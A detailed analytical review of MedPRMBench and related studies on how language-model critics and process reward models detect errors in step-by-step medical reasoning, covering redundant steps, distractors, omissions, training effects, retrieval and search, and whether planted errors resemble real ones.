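That justification is true. The tests are redundant because the diagnosis is already clear, so they would cost time and money without changing the treatment. (The enema is arguably worse than redundant, since barium can leak into the abdomen if the appendix has burst.)

The critics had to evaluate each step independently and mark it as wrong if it contained "a clear medical or logical error". Their instructions didn't mention unnecessary steps. The paper's definition of a wrong step covers factual mistakes, flawed logic, missing prerequisites and contradictions with the case, but not redundancy. The instructions for planting redundant steps even note that the added content may be factually correct. A critic that accepts the MRI scan as correct has therefore followed a reasonable reading of its instructions, but the test counts this as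 a missed error.

If this explanation is right, critics should flag redundant steps about as often as they flag sound ones. Zheng and colleagues don't report that figure, but their other results allow a rough estimate. About 43% of the wrong steps in this slice carry the redundancy label. On chains without redundant steps, the frontier critics' average error recall works out at about 78%. If they catch the other errors in the redundancy slice at the same rate, their recall on redundant steps, $r$, follows from:

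$$56.2 \approx 0.43\,r + 0.57 \times 78$$

This gives an $r$ of about 27%. On the same chains, frontier critics flag 26.5% of sound steps, so on average they seem not to distinguish redundant steps from sound ones. For GPT-5.4, both figures are about 25%. Claude Opus 4.5 may do somewhat better, flagging about 42% of redundant steps and 30% of sound ones. However, estimates for single models are unreliable, and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro is zero.

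Qwen3-8B, prompted as a critic, catches only 47.8% of wrong steps in the redundancy slice, compared with 60.4% overall. After training as a PRM on chains that label redundant steps as wrong, it catches 94.6% of the redundant steps, so even a small model can evidently learn to flag them.

The PRM may have learned only a narrow skill, however. On PRMBench, the mathematics test, redundancy is its weakest category, with a score of 52.8. Planted medical redundancy can also be unusually easy to recognise. In a printed example about a boy with seizures, the added step recommends prolonged monitoring of his brain activity, "although this would not materially change the radiographic differential diagnosis". A model could learn to flag such wording without judging whether a test is needed.

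A simple, more direct check would be to ask critics to flag steps that contribute nothing to the decision, then see whether they catch more redundant steps without flagging many more sound ones. Zheng and colleagues don't report trying this. The existing results show that frontier critics rarely object to needless tests when not asked to, but not whether they can recognise a needless test.

Asking critics to explain their verdicts would also help, because a model can detect a problem and still pass the work. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted single faults in the work of AI agents that operate a simulated health-record system, then had six open-weight models judge the results. In nine of 40 reviewed cases where a judge wrongly passed a run, its explanation mentioned that a value the agent reported contradicted the patient's record. Those verdicts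 were clearly wrong, whereas passing a needless scan is debatable, but in both cases the verdict alone gives little idea of what the model detected.

Redundancy is worth catching in practice. *ClinicalMC* (2026), a test of clinical decision-making, includes needless tests and treatments as a category in its manual analysis of 200 model errors. Song and colleagues suggest adding neutral examples to the training data to help PRMs detect redundancy. A neutral label would suit the appendicitis scan better than "correct" or "wrong".

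### Distracting information and narrowed diagnoses

Frontier critics do slightly worse than usual at both catching errors and accepting sound steps when chains contain distracting information. Results for five of the critics show that these averages combine two different problems. Each cell gives the figure for all corrupted chains first, then the figure for chains with distractors.

| Critic | Error recall (%) | Correct-step acceptance (%) |
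|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5 → 86.6 | 69.1 → 60.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0 → 80.8 | 74.3 → 69.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 70.4 → 62.8 | ≈72 → 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 69.0 → 57.4 | ≈74 → 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.0 → 49.1 | 72.3 → 73.8 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 catch at least as many errors as usual on these chains, but they raise more false alarms. DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mainly miss errors. Improving these critics would therefore require a different remedy for each pair.

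The printed example of a distractor is hard to detect. A woman with diabetes has a mass in her nose, and the correct diagnosis is actinomycosis, a bacterial infection. The corrupted chain cites a made-up consensus statement and statistic from a European medical society to support a diagnosis of a dangerous fungal infection. A critic that can't look up the statement has to judge whether it sounds plausible, and some models may accept it.

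False alarms are a clearer problem on chains with narrowed differentials. Frontier critics catch 74.9% of the wrong steps in these chains, above their overall rate, but accept only 67.8% of the sound ones. Their discrimination score, which counts both kinds of mistake, is about 42, roughly the same as for chains with invented information or circular reasoning.

Some of these false alarms may be due to the labels. In the printed example, a woman has a tumour in the lining of her womb. The first corrupted step jumps from the tumour's protein markers to the conclusion that the cancer has spread from the bowel, and is marked as an error. The next two steps dismiss a cancer that began in the womb and name bowel cancer as the most likely source. Neither is marked as an error, although the original reasoning had excluded bowel cancer because a colonoscopy and other examinations were normal.

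In the distractor example, a step that sets aside a tumour because of the made-up statistic also has no error mark. If the released labels match the printed marks, a critic loses points for correctly objecting to such steps. The released files would need checking, because the printed marks are inconsistent. One chain appears under two error types, with both steps marked in one place and only the first in the other.

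Catching a differential diagnosis that was narrowed too early matters because models make this mistake unprompted. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), annotators found errors in 8.8% of 1,008 evaluations of models' reasoning. The most common errors included settling on a diagnosis too early (premature closure), ending the search for information too soon, and clinging to a first impression.

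### A harder selection of chains

The leading critics scored almost the same on the harder selection, which consists of 700 chains chosen by Zheng and colleagues. In these chains, each wrong step has exactly one type of error, the planted error does not change the final answer, and GPT-4o-mini had failed the underlying question in all eight attempts. From the chains that met these conditions, the team took those with the lowest severity scores, as calculated by a formula.

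Critics seem to do only slightly worse when an error leaves the final answer correct. Frontier critics scored an average of 1.5 points lower on this subset than on the full test. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped the most, by 3.5 points, and GPT-5.4 dropped by 2.6. DeepSeek-R1 dropped by only 0.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the same on both.

Even these small falls may not mean that the errors are harder to spot. The severity score partly reflects the share of steps that are wrong, so the subset probably has fewer wrong steps per chain, and this alone can change a PRMScore. If 27% of the subset's steps were wrong instead of the usual 37%, and GPT-5.4 caught errors and accepted sound steps at its normal rates, it would score about 72.6. It actually scored 72.8.

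The same shift would barely affect Gemini's score, so its score probably fell because its judgments were worse. The shift alone would lower DeepSeek-V3.2's score by nearly four points, so its judgments may have improved even though its score didn't change. Error recall and correct-step acceptance for the subset would settle both questions, but Zheng and colleagues report only the PRMScores.

### Errors of omission

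The trained PRM has low recall on missed prerequisites and missed safety checks. It is unclear whether prompted critics also overlook omissions, because a search found no recall figures by error type for any prompted critic on MedPRMBench.

Frontier critics catch 68.3% of wrong steps on chains with a missed prerequisite, slightly below their overall 71.1%, but 76.2% on chains with a missed safety check. The method used above for redundant steps gives an estimated recall of roughly 60% for the missed prerequisites themselves and nearly 90% for the missed safety checks. These estimates are even less certain than the one for redundancy, because only about a third of the wrong steps in each slice carry the relevant label. If critics catch the other errors slightly more or less often than assumed, the estimates could easily be off by ten percentage points.

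The strongest evidence that models struggle with omissions comes from clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that check a note against the transcript of a consultation. They built 500 pairs of notes, each with a sound note and a copy with one flaw, either a missing fact or something added or altered. They measured how often a model scored the flawed copy below the sound one, where guessing would give 0.5.

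Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the prompt and taking votes changed how many notes the judges flagged but did not make them usefully better at finding omissions. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note helped, but even the version that caught the most omissions flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had one, and it also flagged 6.2% of sound notes. Fox and colleagues point to an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to models.

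Omissions may be easier to catch in a reasoning chain than in a note, where a missing fact leaves no text for the judge to flag. MedPRMBench puts the error label on the step that proceeds without the missing check, and that step may contain a claim that a critic can dispute. For example, one corrupted step treats contrast dye as safe because the patient has no known allergies, then goes straight to the scan. A critic could flag that reasoning as too weak without noticing that nobody has checked the patient's kidneys.

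In Ghafouri's tests on health-record agents, the judges could see every action and flagged 95% of runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Ghafouri also subtracts the share of matching correct runs that the judges flagged, which leaves at most 74 percentage points, so they must have flagged at least 21% of the correct runs. For wrong patients, doses, units and codes, the difference was 83 to 93 points. The hardest fault to detect was a misreported value from the record, which the judges flagged in only 49% of runs with that fault.

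*Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) reports a more favourable result for a model that looked specifically for omissions in clinical reasoning. A clinical expert reviewed a sample of the model's judgments and found that 97.8% of the omissions it had flagged were real. This figure does not show how many omissions the model missed.

MedPRMBench's public test set could settle which kinds of error critics miss in step-by-step reasoning. Its files link each wrong step to its error types, so anyone with a critic's verdicts can count how many of the 1,124 missed prerequisites and 1,900 missed safety checks the critic flagged. Even for the missed prerequisites, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points.

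Zheng and colleagues could presumably do this without rerunning any model if they kept the verdicts behind their published scores. They would also need to report false alarms on the same chains, since critics such as QwQ-32B flag nearly everything. Running the critics again with instructions that explicitly mention missing checks would show how much of any weakness comes from the task's wording.

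## What training, reference material and tools add

The critics compared so far had only a prompt and their existing medical knowledge. Zheng and colleagues also trained a checker on data from their own benchmark, and other groups have built checkers that read guidelines or search the medical literature while judging. Training makes by far the largest difference to scores on MedPRMBench, although part of this comes from learning how the test works. The evidence on retrieval and search is weaker because it mostly concerns choosing right answers rather than finding wrong steps.

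### Training on the benchmark's own data

Zheng and colleagues turned Qwen3-8B into a PRM using 6,870 questions from the benchmark's training split. Each question comes with a clean chain and a corrupted one, which makes 13,740 chains. Training works like this:

1. The model reads an instruction to judge each step, then the question, then the chain, with a special marker after every step.
2. At each marker, the model produces a score for every symbol that could come next. Only two matter here, the plus sign and the minus sign. Their scores, $z_+$ and $z_-$, give the probability that step $i$ is sound:

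$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+} + e^{z_-}}$$

3. The training program compares $p_i$ with the label $y_i$, which is 1 for a sound step and 0 for a wrong one, and computes a loss:

$$L = -\sum_i \left[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i) \,\right]$$

4. It then adjusts all of the model's weights to reduce the loss. The text between the markers adds nothing to it.

If the process reward model (PRM) gives a sound step a 0.9 probability of being correct, that step adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a wrong step given the same probability adds about 2.3. Training took a single pass through the data, with only 215 updates. In use, the PRM flags a step when its probability of being correct, $p_i$, falls below 0.5.

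The team repeated the training with a smaller Qwen model and with a Llama model. The table sets the results beside two prompted critics.

| Checker | PRMScore | Error recall (%) | Correct-step acceptance (%) | Discrimination | Clean chains with a false alarm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 57.5 | 60.4 | ≈57 | ≈17 | – |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 53 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 86.6 | 75.7 | 95.2 | 71 | 2.0 |
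| Qwen3-4B, trained | 86.4 | 83.0 | 89.8 | 73 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 87.2 | 81.1 | 92.3 | 73 | 2.5 |

The trained Qwen3-8B catches slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.4 and leads only because it raises fewer false alarms. It flags about 5% of the sound steps in corrupted chains, while GPT-5.4 flags about 26%. About nine in ten of Qwen3-8B's flags are correct, compared with two in three for GPT-5.4.

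The PRM's false alarms are even rarer in error-free chains, which average 8.4 steps. Only 2.0% of these chains contain a false alarm, but about a third would if the PRM flagged 5% of sound steps there too, independently of one another. Nearly all of its false alarms therefore fall in chains that contain an error, and some may be valid objections to steps that build on the error but aren't labeled as errors.

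The three trained models have almost the same PRMScore but balance catching errors against avoiding false alarms differently. Qwen3-4B catches 83.0% of errors but raises false alarms on three times as many clean chains as Qwen3-8B. It does as well overall at half the size, though it presumably has less medical knowledge, so medical knowledge is probably not the main difference between the trained models and the prompted ones.

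### Why this isn't a fair win over untrained critics

The PRM was trained on thousands of labelled examples of what the test counts as an error, while GPT-5.4 had only a short instruction. For example, the test counts accurate but unnecessary steps as errors. The training data contains many examples of this, but the critics' prompt doesn't mention it.

The training and test chains also got their errors from the same procedure, which used the same list of 14 error types, and physicians from the same group reviewed them. A model can learn the patterns of that procedure as well as medicine, and there are signs that this one relies partly on wording. It can also learn how common errors are, because half the chains in both sets were corrupted, and about a third of the steps in those chains were wrong.

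The PRM is also scored differently from the frontier critics. Its verdicts come from probabilities with a cut-off at 0.5, while the critics write out plus and minus signs. Zheng and colleagues therefore describe the critics as a reference point and label their own model's result "in-distribution".

A fairer comparison would fine-tune a frontier model on the same 13,740 chains, or at least put a few dozen labelled chains in its prompt. The published comparison does neither, but it does show that a small model can learn this task with little compute when the errors it will face resemble those it trained on. A hospital might get a similar benefit if it first collected labelled examples of its own system's mistakes.

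### What the physicians and the examples contribute

Comparing versions of the trained PRM avoids most of these problems because every version has the same advantage. To measure the value of physician review, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the automatically produced data for the same questions, without physicians' corrections. They ran each version three times with different random seeds.

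Review raised error recall from 70.1% to 76.7% and PRMScore by 1.7 points. It also cut the share of clean chains with a false alarm from 5.6% to 2.1%. However, the share of sound steps that the PRM accepted in corrupted chains fell by 2 points.

Physicians also corrected the test labels, so some of the 6.55 points probably reflects learning the reviewers' conventions. Review raises the PRM's AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen wrong step below a randomly chosen sound one, by only 0.8 points. Much of the recall gain may therefore come from where scores fall relative to the 0.5 cut-off, rather than from better ordering of steps.

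The next experiment tested the effect of training on examples of a particular error type. The team trained one model without any of the questions whose corrupted chains contained that error, such as a missed safety check. For comparison, they trained another model after removing the same number of questions, matched for source, severity, chain length and number of errors, while keeping nearly all the examples of that error. The table shows how many percentage points better or worse the second model did than the first.

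| Examples kept | Recall for that error type | PRMScore | Clean chains with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed safety check | +20.2 | +0.6 | +1.6 |
| Wrong medical fact or evidence | +10.1 | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Missed prerequisite | +7.4 | 0.0 | +1.3 |
| Wrong timing or sequence | +6.1 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Contradiction between steps | −2.6 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Examples improve detection of missed safety checks the most. They help less with missed prerequisites, and the full PRM still misses nearly half of those, so more data of the same kind may not be enough. The small loss for contradictions is hard to interpret because almost every chain with a contradiction also contains another error.

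False alarms on clean chains increase in every row, so the examples make the model somewhat more likely to flag steps in general. That explains part of the recall gains, though surely not all of the 20 points.

PRMScore barely reflects these improvements. A model that catches a fifth more of the missed safety checks scores only 0.6 points higher, and one that catches 7.4 points more of the missed prerequisites scores no higher. Anyone choosing training data by PRMScore alone would conclude that the prerequisite examples didn't help.

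### Transfer between medicine and mathematics

The medical PRM works to some extent on a test outside medicine, which suggests that training taught it more than the quirks of MedPRMBench. With no further training, the medical Qwen3-8B scores 55.3 on ProcessBench, a mathematics test in which a model must find the earliest error. It ranks fourth among the ten PRMs that Zheng and colleagues compare, in a statistical tie with the second and third but well behind the leader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores 73.1. It also beats Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model prompted as a critic, which scores 52.7.

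Before training, the same Qwen3-8B scored only 10.8 on ProcessBench, but most of the 44-point gain is weak evidence of better error-finding, because the untrained model had never learned to express verdicts as plus and minus probabilities and its scores vary widely with the prompt. For a better comparison on PRMBench, the other mathematics test, the team adjusted the untrained model's cut-off until it accepted about 98% of sound steps, as the trained model does. The untrained model then caught about 8% of the errors, compared with 24.7% for the trained model. Training on medical chains therefore gave a real but modest improvement in finding mathematical errors, though training on step labels from another subject might have done the same.

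Scores also depend on the base model. Of the three versions, the Llama one scores highest on MedPRMBench but lowest on the mathematics benchmark ProcessBench, at 25.2. Qwen3 probably has more mathematical knowledge to start with and learns from the medical training how to apply it to checking.

The team also ran the reverse test, using six PRMs built for mathematics or general reasoning on the medical chains. To rule out a faulty set-up, it required each model to come within 10% of its published score on every part of ProcessBench, and three did. The best of these three, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, found 31.7% of the medical errors, accepted 94.5% of sound steps and reached a PRMScore of 62.7. The other two found about 5% of the errors.

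Zheng and colleagues call this transfer asymmetric, since mathematical PRMs miss most clinical errors while the medical PRM stays competitive in mathematics. The best models in each direction don't really bear that out. MedPRMBench and PRMBench share a design, with planted errors and a verdict on every step, so they are the natural pair to compare:

| PRM and test | PRMScore | Error recall (%) | Correct-step acceptance (%) |
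|---|---|---|---|
| Medical PRM on PRMBench | 64.3 | 24.7 | 97.8 |
| Best mathematical PRM on MedPRMBench | 62.7 | 31.7 | 94.5 |

Process reward models (PRMs) trained on medicine or mathematics miss most of the errors in the other field, so neither kind of training produces a general error-finder. The medical PRM looks competitive on PRMBench largely because the mathematical PRMs also do poorly there, with a top score of 65.5.

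### Checking steps against guidelines

A small model can't store every guideline and drug interaction in its weights, so one remedy is to give it the relevant text. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model (PRM) that uses such text.

The training set was built from exam questions and model-written solutions. For each question, a retrieval system searched four collections (clinical guidelines, medical textbooks, the clinical reference work StatPearls, and texts on rare diseases) and kept the 32 most relevant documents. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then read the question, the correct answer, the solution and as many of the documents as would fit, and marked each step of the solution 1 or 0. Labelling the whole training set cost about $20.

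Finally, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict those marks from the documents, the question and the solution, without seeing the answer. The loss is the same as above. When Med-PRM judges new solutions, it again gets retrieved documents along with the steps.

In one published example, a pregnant patient has too much amniotic fluid, and step 5 of a solution wrongly attributes this to a blockage in the fetus's urinary tract. According to the retrieved text, such a blockage reduces the fluid. Med-PRM's scores drop sharply from step 5 onwards, while the scores of a conventional process reward model (PRM) without documents stay fairly high for the last two steps.

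The system searches only once per question, using the question and a whole solution as its query. If step 7 makes an odd claim about a drug, the system doesn't run a separate search for that drug. "Checked against guidelines" therefore means only that the input included some relevant pages.

Gemini's labels agree fairly well with expert judgment. Two senior medical students judged 180 steps from solutions to six questions, and a physician settled the final marks. On the three harder questions, Gemini's marks had a correlation of 0.71 with theirs. The correlation was only 0.31 to 0.34 for labels from the sampling method described earlier, which asks whether a step can still lead to the right answer. Both methods use the correct answer, so the answer key alone can't explain the difference. But six questions is a very small sample, and a checker in a clinic would have no answer key. The figures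 support using Gemini as a cheap source of training labels, but they don't show how accurate the finished PRM is.

On MedPRMBench, the released Med-PRM model catches 83.8% of wrong steps but accepts only about 40% of sound ones, which gives it a low PRMScore of 56.1. Its discrimination of about 24 is still better than that of most open critics, so it has some ability to tell wrong steps from sound ones, but it flags far too many sound steps.

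Zheng and colleagues apparently ran Med-PRM without its documents. They describe converting each chain into their own PRM's format, which contains the question and the reasoning, and they mention no retrieval. Yun and colleagues had trained Med-PRM on inputs that could be up to three quarters documents. The score of 56.1 therefore reflects how a retrieval-based checker performs without retrieval, not how well it checks reasoning against guidelines.

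Differences in labelling conventions may add to the over-flagging. Gemini's instructions required a 0 for any explanation that didn't match the correct answer, and the human annotators also failed steps that relied on an earlier critical error, but MedPRMBench leaves some such steps unmarked. A rerun with documents would show how much each cause contributes, and it would take little effort because the model and the benchmark are both public.

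### Picking among 64 answers

Both teams also used their PRMs to choose among 64 model-written solutions to each exam question, with each solution $S_j$ scored by its worst step. If $r_j$ is that score, weighted voting adds up the scores behind each answer $a$ and picks the largest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j\,:\,\text{answer}(S_j)=a} r_j$$

If 30 solutions give answer A with an average score of 0.4 and 25 give answer B with an average score of 0.6, A wins a plain vote, but B wins the vote weighted by score, 15 to 12.

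Zheng et al. and Yun et al. used the same three models to write answers and the same exam set, the four-option version of MedQA. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model writing the answers | PRM | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Top-scored solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Benchmark-trained PRM | 75.1 | 76.1 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Med-PRM | 74.9 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
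| Meerkat-8B | Benchmark-trained PRM | 75.8 | 76.0 | 70.1 |
| Meerkat-8B | Med-PRM | 76.0 | 80.4 | 80.0 |
| UltraMedical-8B | Benchmark-trained PRM | 78.0 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| UltraMedical-8B | Med-PRM | 75.6 | 79.9 | 76.4 |

The benchmark-trained PRM performed similarly on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance-exam questions. Weighted voting gained 0.3 to 0.5 points. For all three models, choosing the top-scored solution did worse than a plain vote.

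Picking the top-scored solution is risky because the PRM misses about a quarter of errors, even on the kind of data it was trained on. The highest-scored of 64 solutions is often one whose errors the PRM has missed. Voting across the solutions averages out such mistakes.

The first version of the paper made the PRM look much more useful, with gains of 3.2 to 6.7 points. Those figures compared weighted voting with the average accuracy of a single answer, so they include everything that plain voting achieves. For Meerkat-8B, accuracy averaged over the two exams rose from 63.1% for a single answer to 69.1% with a plain vote and 69.8% with the PRM. The PRM's share of the 6.7-point gain was 0.7. For the other two models it was 0.5 and 0.9, much the same as in the revised paper. (The first version also describes its weighted method as choosing the answer whose best solution has the highest score.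 That would be identical to taking the top-scored solution, yet the two have different results, so the description must be wrong.)

Med-PRM helps considerably more, improving on a plain vote by 3.4 to 4.3 points on MedQA, even though its PRMScore is 30 points lower. One possible explanation is that Med-PRM had its retrieved documents this time. Yun and colleagues report that a version trained without documents did worse but still outperformed PRMs trained on labels from the sampling method.

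Training data probably matters at least as much. Med-PRM was trained on model-written solutions to more than 10,000 MedQA training questions, including the models' natural mistakes. Its labels penalized disagreement with the correct answer, which made its training similar to the task of choosing answers. The benchmark-trained PRM learned to spot planted errors, many of which leave the answer unchanged. A hospital that wants to flag doubtful steps may well need a different checker from a developer who wants higher exam scores.

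### A verifier that searches as it judges

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of Med-PRM, which searches only once. The paper's verifier, Med-TIV, can search any number of times while it reasons about a question and its solution. When it lacks a fact, it writes a query and receives the three best matches from about 24 million snippets of research abstracts and textbooks. It then gives the whole solution a verdict of 1 for error-free or 0 for flawed. It doesn't mark individual steps, although its written reasoning may identify the error.

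In the printed example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. The solution gives the cause as a taxane, a type of cancer drug. Med-TIV searches for the side effects of cisplatin, the usual drug for this cancer, finds that it damages hearing, and rejects the solution.

Zhang and colleagues trained Med-TIV by reinforcement learning, with no examples of good searches to copy. The model judges the same solution several times. An attempt earns a reward $R$ of 1 if the verdict matches the label and the output follows the required format, and normally 0 otherwise. The training signal for attempt $i$ out of $G$ is its reward minus the group's average:

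$$\hat A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

If three of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a training signal of +0.625 and each failure gets −0.375, and training makes the successful searches and arguments more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every signal is zero. The team therefore kept only solutions on which some attempts succeeded and others failed, and refilled the set to 20,000 for each of two rounds.

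The labels, one per solution, came from Med-PRM's training data. Zhang and colleagues call them human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues describe no human marking on that scale, so the labels probably record only whether the final answer matched the exam key. If so, training rewards Med-TIV for approving flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, a known weakness of checking only final answers.

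The published tests can't reveal this, because they too measure only final answers. A model writes 32 solutions, Med-TIV discards those it judges flawed, and the rest vote. The results on MedQA are as follows:

| Model writing the answers | Single answer (%) | Majority vote (%) | Vote after Med-TIV's filter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0 | 66.4 | 75.3 |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0 | 74.2 | 75.7 |
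| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 |

Qwen2.5-7B gains 8.9 points over voting, but all three models end up at 75 to 76%, regardless of their starting accuracy. Med-TIV is built on Llama-3.1-8B, which gets 74.9% on the same exam with voting over 64 of its own answers. The verifier may largely be answering the question itself and keeping the solutions that agree. The bladder cancer example is consistent with this, since Med-TIV works through the options and picks its own answer before it gives a verdict.

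That can't be the full explanation, because a verifier built on Qwen2.5-7B also raised the accuracy of that model's own answers to 72.4%, six points above a plain vote. Reinforcement learning evidently added something that the base model's votes did not contain.

Search adds little by comparison. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B's answers, a verifier trained without search reached 69.6% on MedQA, and search raised this to 70.5%. With AlphaMed-7B's answers, search raised the score from 76.1% to 77.1%. Each gain is about a dozen questions out of 1,273 and could be chance, although the score rose in both comparisons.

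Med-TIV also beat Med-PRM, by 75.3% to 70.0% on Qwen2.5-7B's answers, but the comparison may have put Med-PRM at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues gave both systems the same documents, so Med-PRM worked from three research abstracts or textbook passages instead of the longer selection of guidelines and textbooks it had trained on.

Exam questions may understate the benefits of search, since models have already learned most of what the exams cover. Search should help more with wrong medical facts and fake citations. In MedPRMBench's distractor example, a search for the made-up European consensus statement would find nothing, which would strongly suggest that the step is wrong. Search would help less with an invented blood result, which a critic can catch only by rereading the case. Even with the right document, a model may not notice what is missing from the reasoning. The judges of clinical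 notes that Fox and colleagues tested had the full transcript and still overlooked most omissions. Running GPT-5.4 on MedPRMBench with and without a search tool, and measuring recall separately for each error type, would test these guesses.

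## Whether results on planted errors hold for real ones

Nearly all the scores so far come from planted errors, which are practical because the builders of a test know where each one is. But a doctor or a model that makes a real mistake usually goes on to write text that fits it, whereas a planted error sits among steps written with the right answer in mind. A critic could be good at noticing when a step clashes with the steps around it and still miss real errors.

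Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may differ from natural ones. They ran several checks on their data that help show how much any difference matters, and other groups have tested models on real errors in clinical text.

### Traces in the wording

In one check, Zheng and colleagues measured how well wrong steps can be identified from their wording alone. They trained a simple classifier that uses only the words in one step, with more weight on rare words. It had no access to the question, the other steps or the error type. To remove easy clues, they matched wrong steps with sound ones from the same source, at the same position in chains of the same length, with the same number of words and nearly the same number of characters.

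On these 7,778 steps, the classifier reached a PRMScore of 67.6. Given a random pair of one wrong step and one sound step, it picked the wrong one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier only counts words and can't follow an argument, so the planted errors must differ from sound steps in their wording. The result doesn't show which words matter, but words such as "definitively" in the overconfident steps are likely candidates.

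The classifier's score of 67.6 isn't comparable with the critics' scores in the main ranking, though it would put the classifier above every open critic and level with DeepSeek-R1. The classifier was trained on labelled steps, while the critics had only a prompt. It was also tested on a selected sample, presumably with equal numbers of wrong and sound steps, whereas about 37% of the steps in the critics' chains were wrong.

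The trained PRM would be a fairer comparison because it also learned from labels, but Zheng and colleagues don't report its score on the matched steps. Across all corrupted chains, it ranks a wrong step below a sound one 95% of the time, so it evidently uses much more than the words of isolated steps, although this sample differs from the matched one.

Real errors may also be associated with particular words. For example, if models often make mistakes about rare drugs, the names of those drugs would predict errors. Training the same classifier on real errors would show whether planted errors are easier to recognise.

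### Whether the checker reads the case

As a second check, Zheng and colleagues replaced each chain's question and answer options with those of another question of similar length from the same source, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The trained PRM then judged all the chains again.

When the reasoning chains no longer matched the patient in the question, the PRM gave the same verdict as before on 96.7% of steps. The figure was 95.4% on corrupted chains, which implies about 98% on clean ones. The PRM had already accepted nearly every step of the clean chains, and it still accepted almost all of them after the mismatch. A doctor would immediately object to reasoning about a pregnant woman's scan in response to a question about an elderly man's chest pain.

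The PRM therefore seems to rely mostly on the reasoning itself. When given the wrong case, it still ranked wrong steps below sound ones 93.4% of the time on corrupted chains, compared with 95.2% when given the right case. Even on errors where the patient's details should matter most, its verdicts rarely changed. They stayed the same on 96.6% of steps with knowledge that doesn't fit the patient and on 92.7% of steps with a missed safety check.

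This makes the PRM's 86.4% recall on invented information look less impressive. A checker has to compare the chain with the case to establish that a blood result is invented, and this PRM apparently does little of that. It may instead recognise typical inventions by their wording or by a clash with neighbouring steps. Neither would help much with a real invention that is consistent with the rest of the reasoning.

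The swap doesn't measure accuracy, because the original labels no longer apply once the question changes. It also doesn't show that the PRM has no information about the patient. Many chains restate the main findings, so the PRM can get much of the case from the reasoning. Its training also never included a mismatched question, so it wasn't taught to flag one.

Zheng and colleagues report results of the swap only for their own PRM, and prompted critics may rely much more on the patient's case. In Ghafouri's tests on health-record agents, access to the clinical evidence made the judges significantly more reliable. When the judges saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. Running GPT-5.4 on the swapped questions would show whether it detects the change of patient.

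### Expert-written and generated chains

Corrupted machine-written text might be easier to check than human reasoning. In the test set, 57% of the original chains come from expert-written case reasoning, and models wrote the other 43%. If critics merely recognised damaged machine text, they should find more errors in the model-written chains.

Most of the models find fewer real errors than planted ones. The table gives error recall for the trained PRM and the six open critics that answered in a fixed format.

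| Checker | Expert-written chains (%) | Generated chains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained PRM | 81.3 | 69.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 47.3 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.5 | 54.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 43.6 | 35.4 |
| Meerkat-8B | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.1 | 77.2 |

The two exceptions flag most steps whether or not they contain an error, so their recall is weak evidence of what they recognise. For the other models, the result is evidence against the concern that generated chains make the test easy.

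Models planted the errors in both the expert-written and the generated chains. In an expert-written chain, a planted step is machine-written text among human sentences, so a checker might notice the change of style rather than the error. This clue is much weaker in a generated chain, where a model wrote everything. Recall was higher on expert-written chains, as would be expected if checkers used the clue.

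The gap may have other causes. The expert-written chains come from case reports and most of the generated ones from exam questions, so the medical content differs. Zheng and colleagues give no false-alarm rates for the two groups, and some critics may simply flag more steps in expert-written chains. To test the style explanation, someone could have a model paraphrase every step of the expert-written chains, including the sound ones, and measure recall again.

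### The same models as voters and critics

Panels of three language models voted on the physicians' corrections, and a correction needed two votes to pass. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 voted on changes to the error labels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replaced Opus for corrections to the reasoning. Across the training and test data, the team dropped the 1,600 cases in which a panel rejected a correction.

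Zheng and colleagues added the vote to guard against the subjectivity of individual reviewers. The models had to support a correction if the physician had found a genuine error in the reasoning, and reject it if the reasoning was medically sound and the criticism was too strict or a matter of preference. The votes determined only whether a case was kept, and never changed a label. Some filter was reasonable, since two physicians working independently agreed on only 85% of step labels.

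But a second physician had already checked nearly every record. In most of the dropped cases, the team probably let the models overrule a correction that two physicians had accepted. A third physician could have settled these disputes without involving any model that the team later tested.

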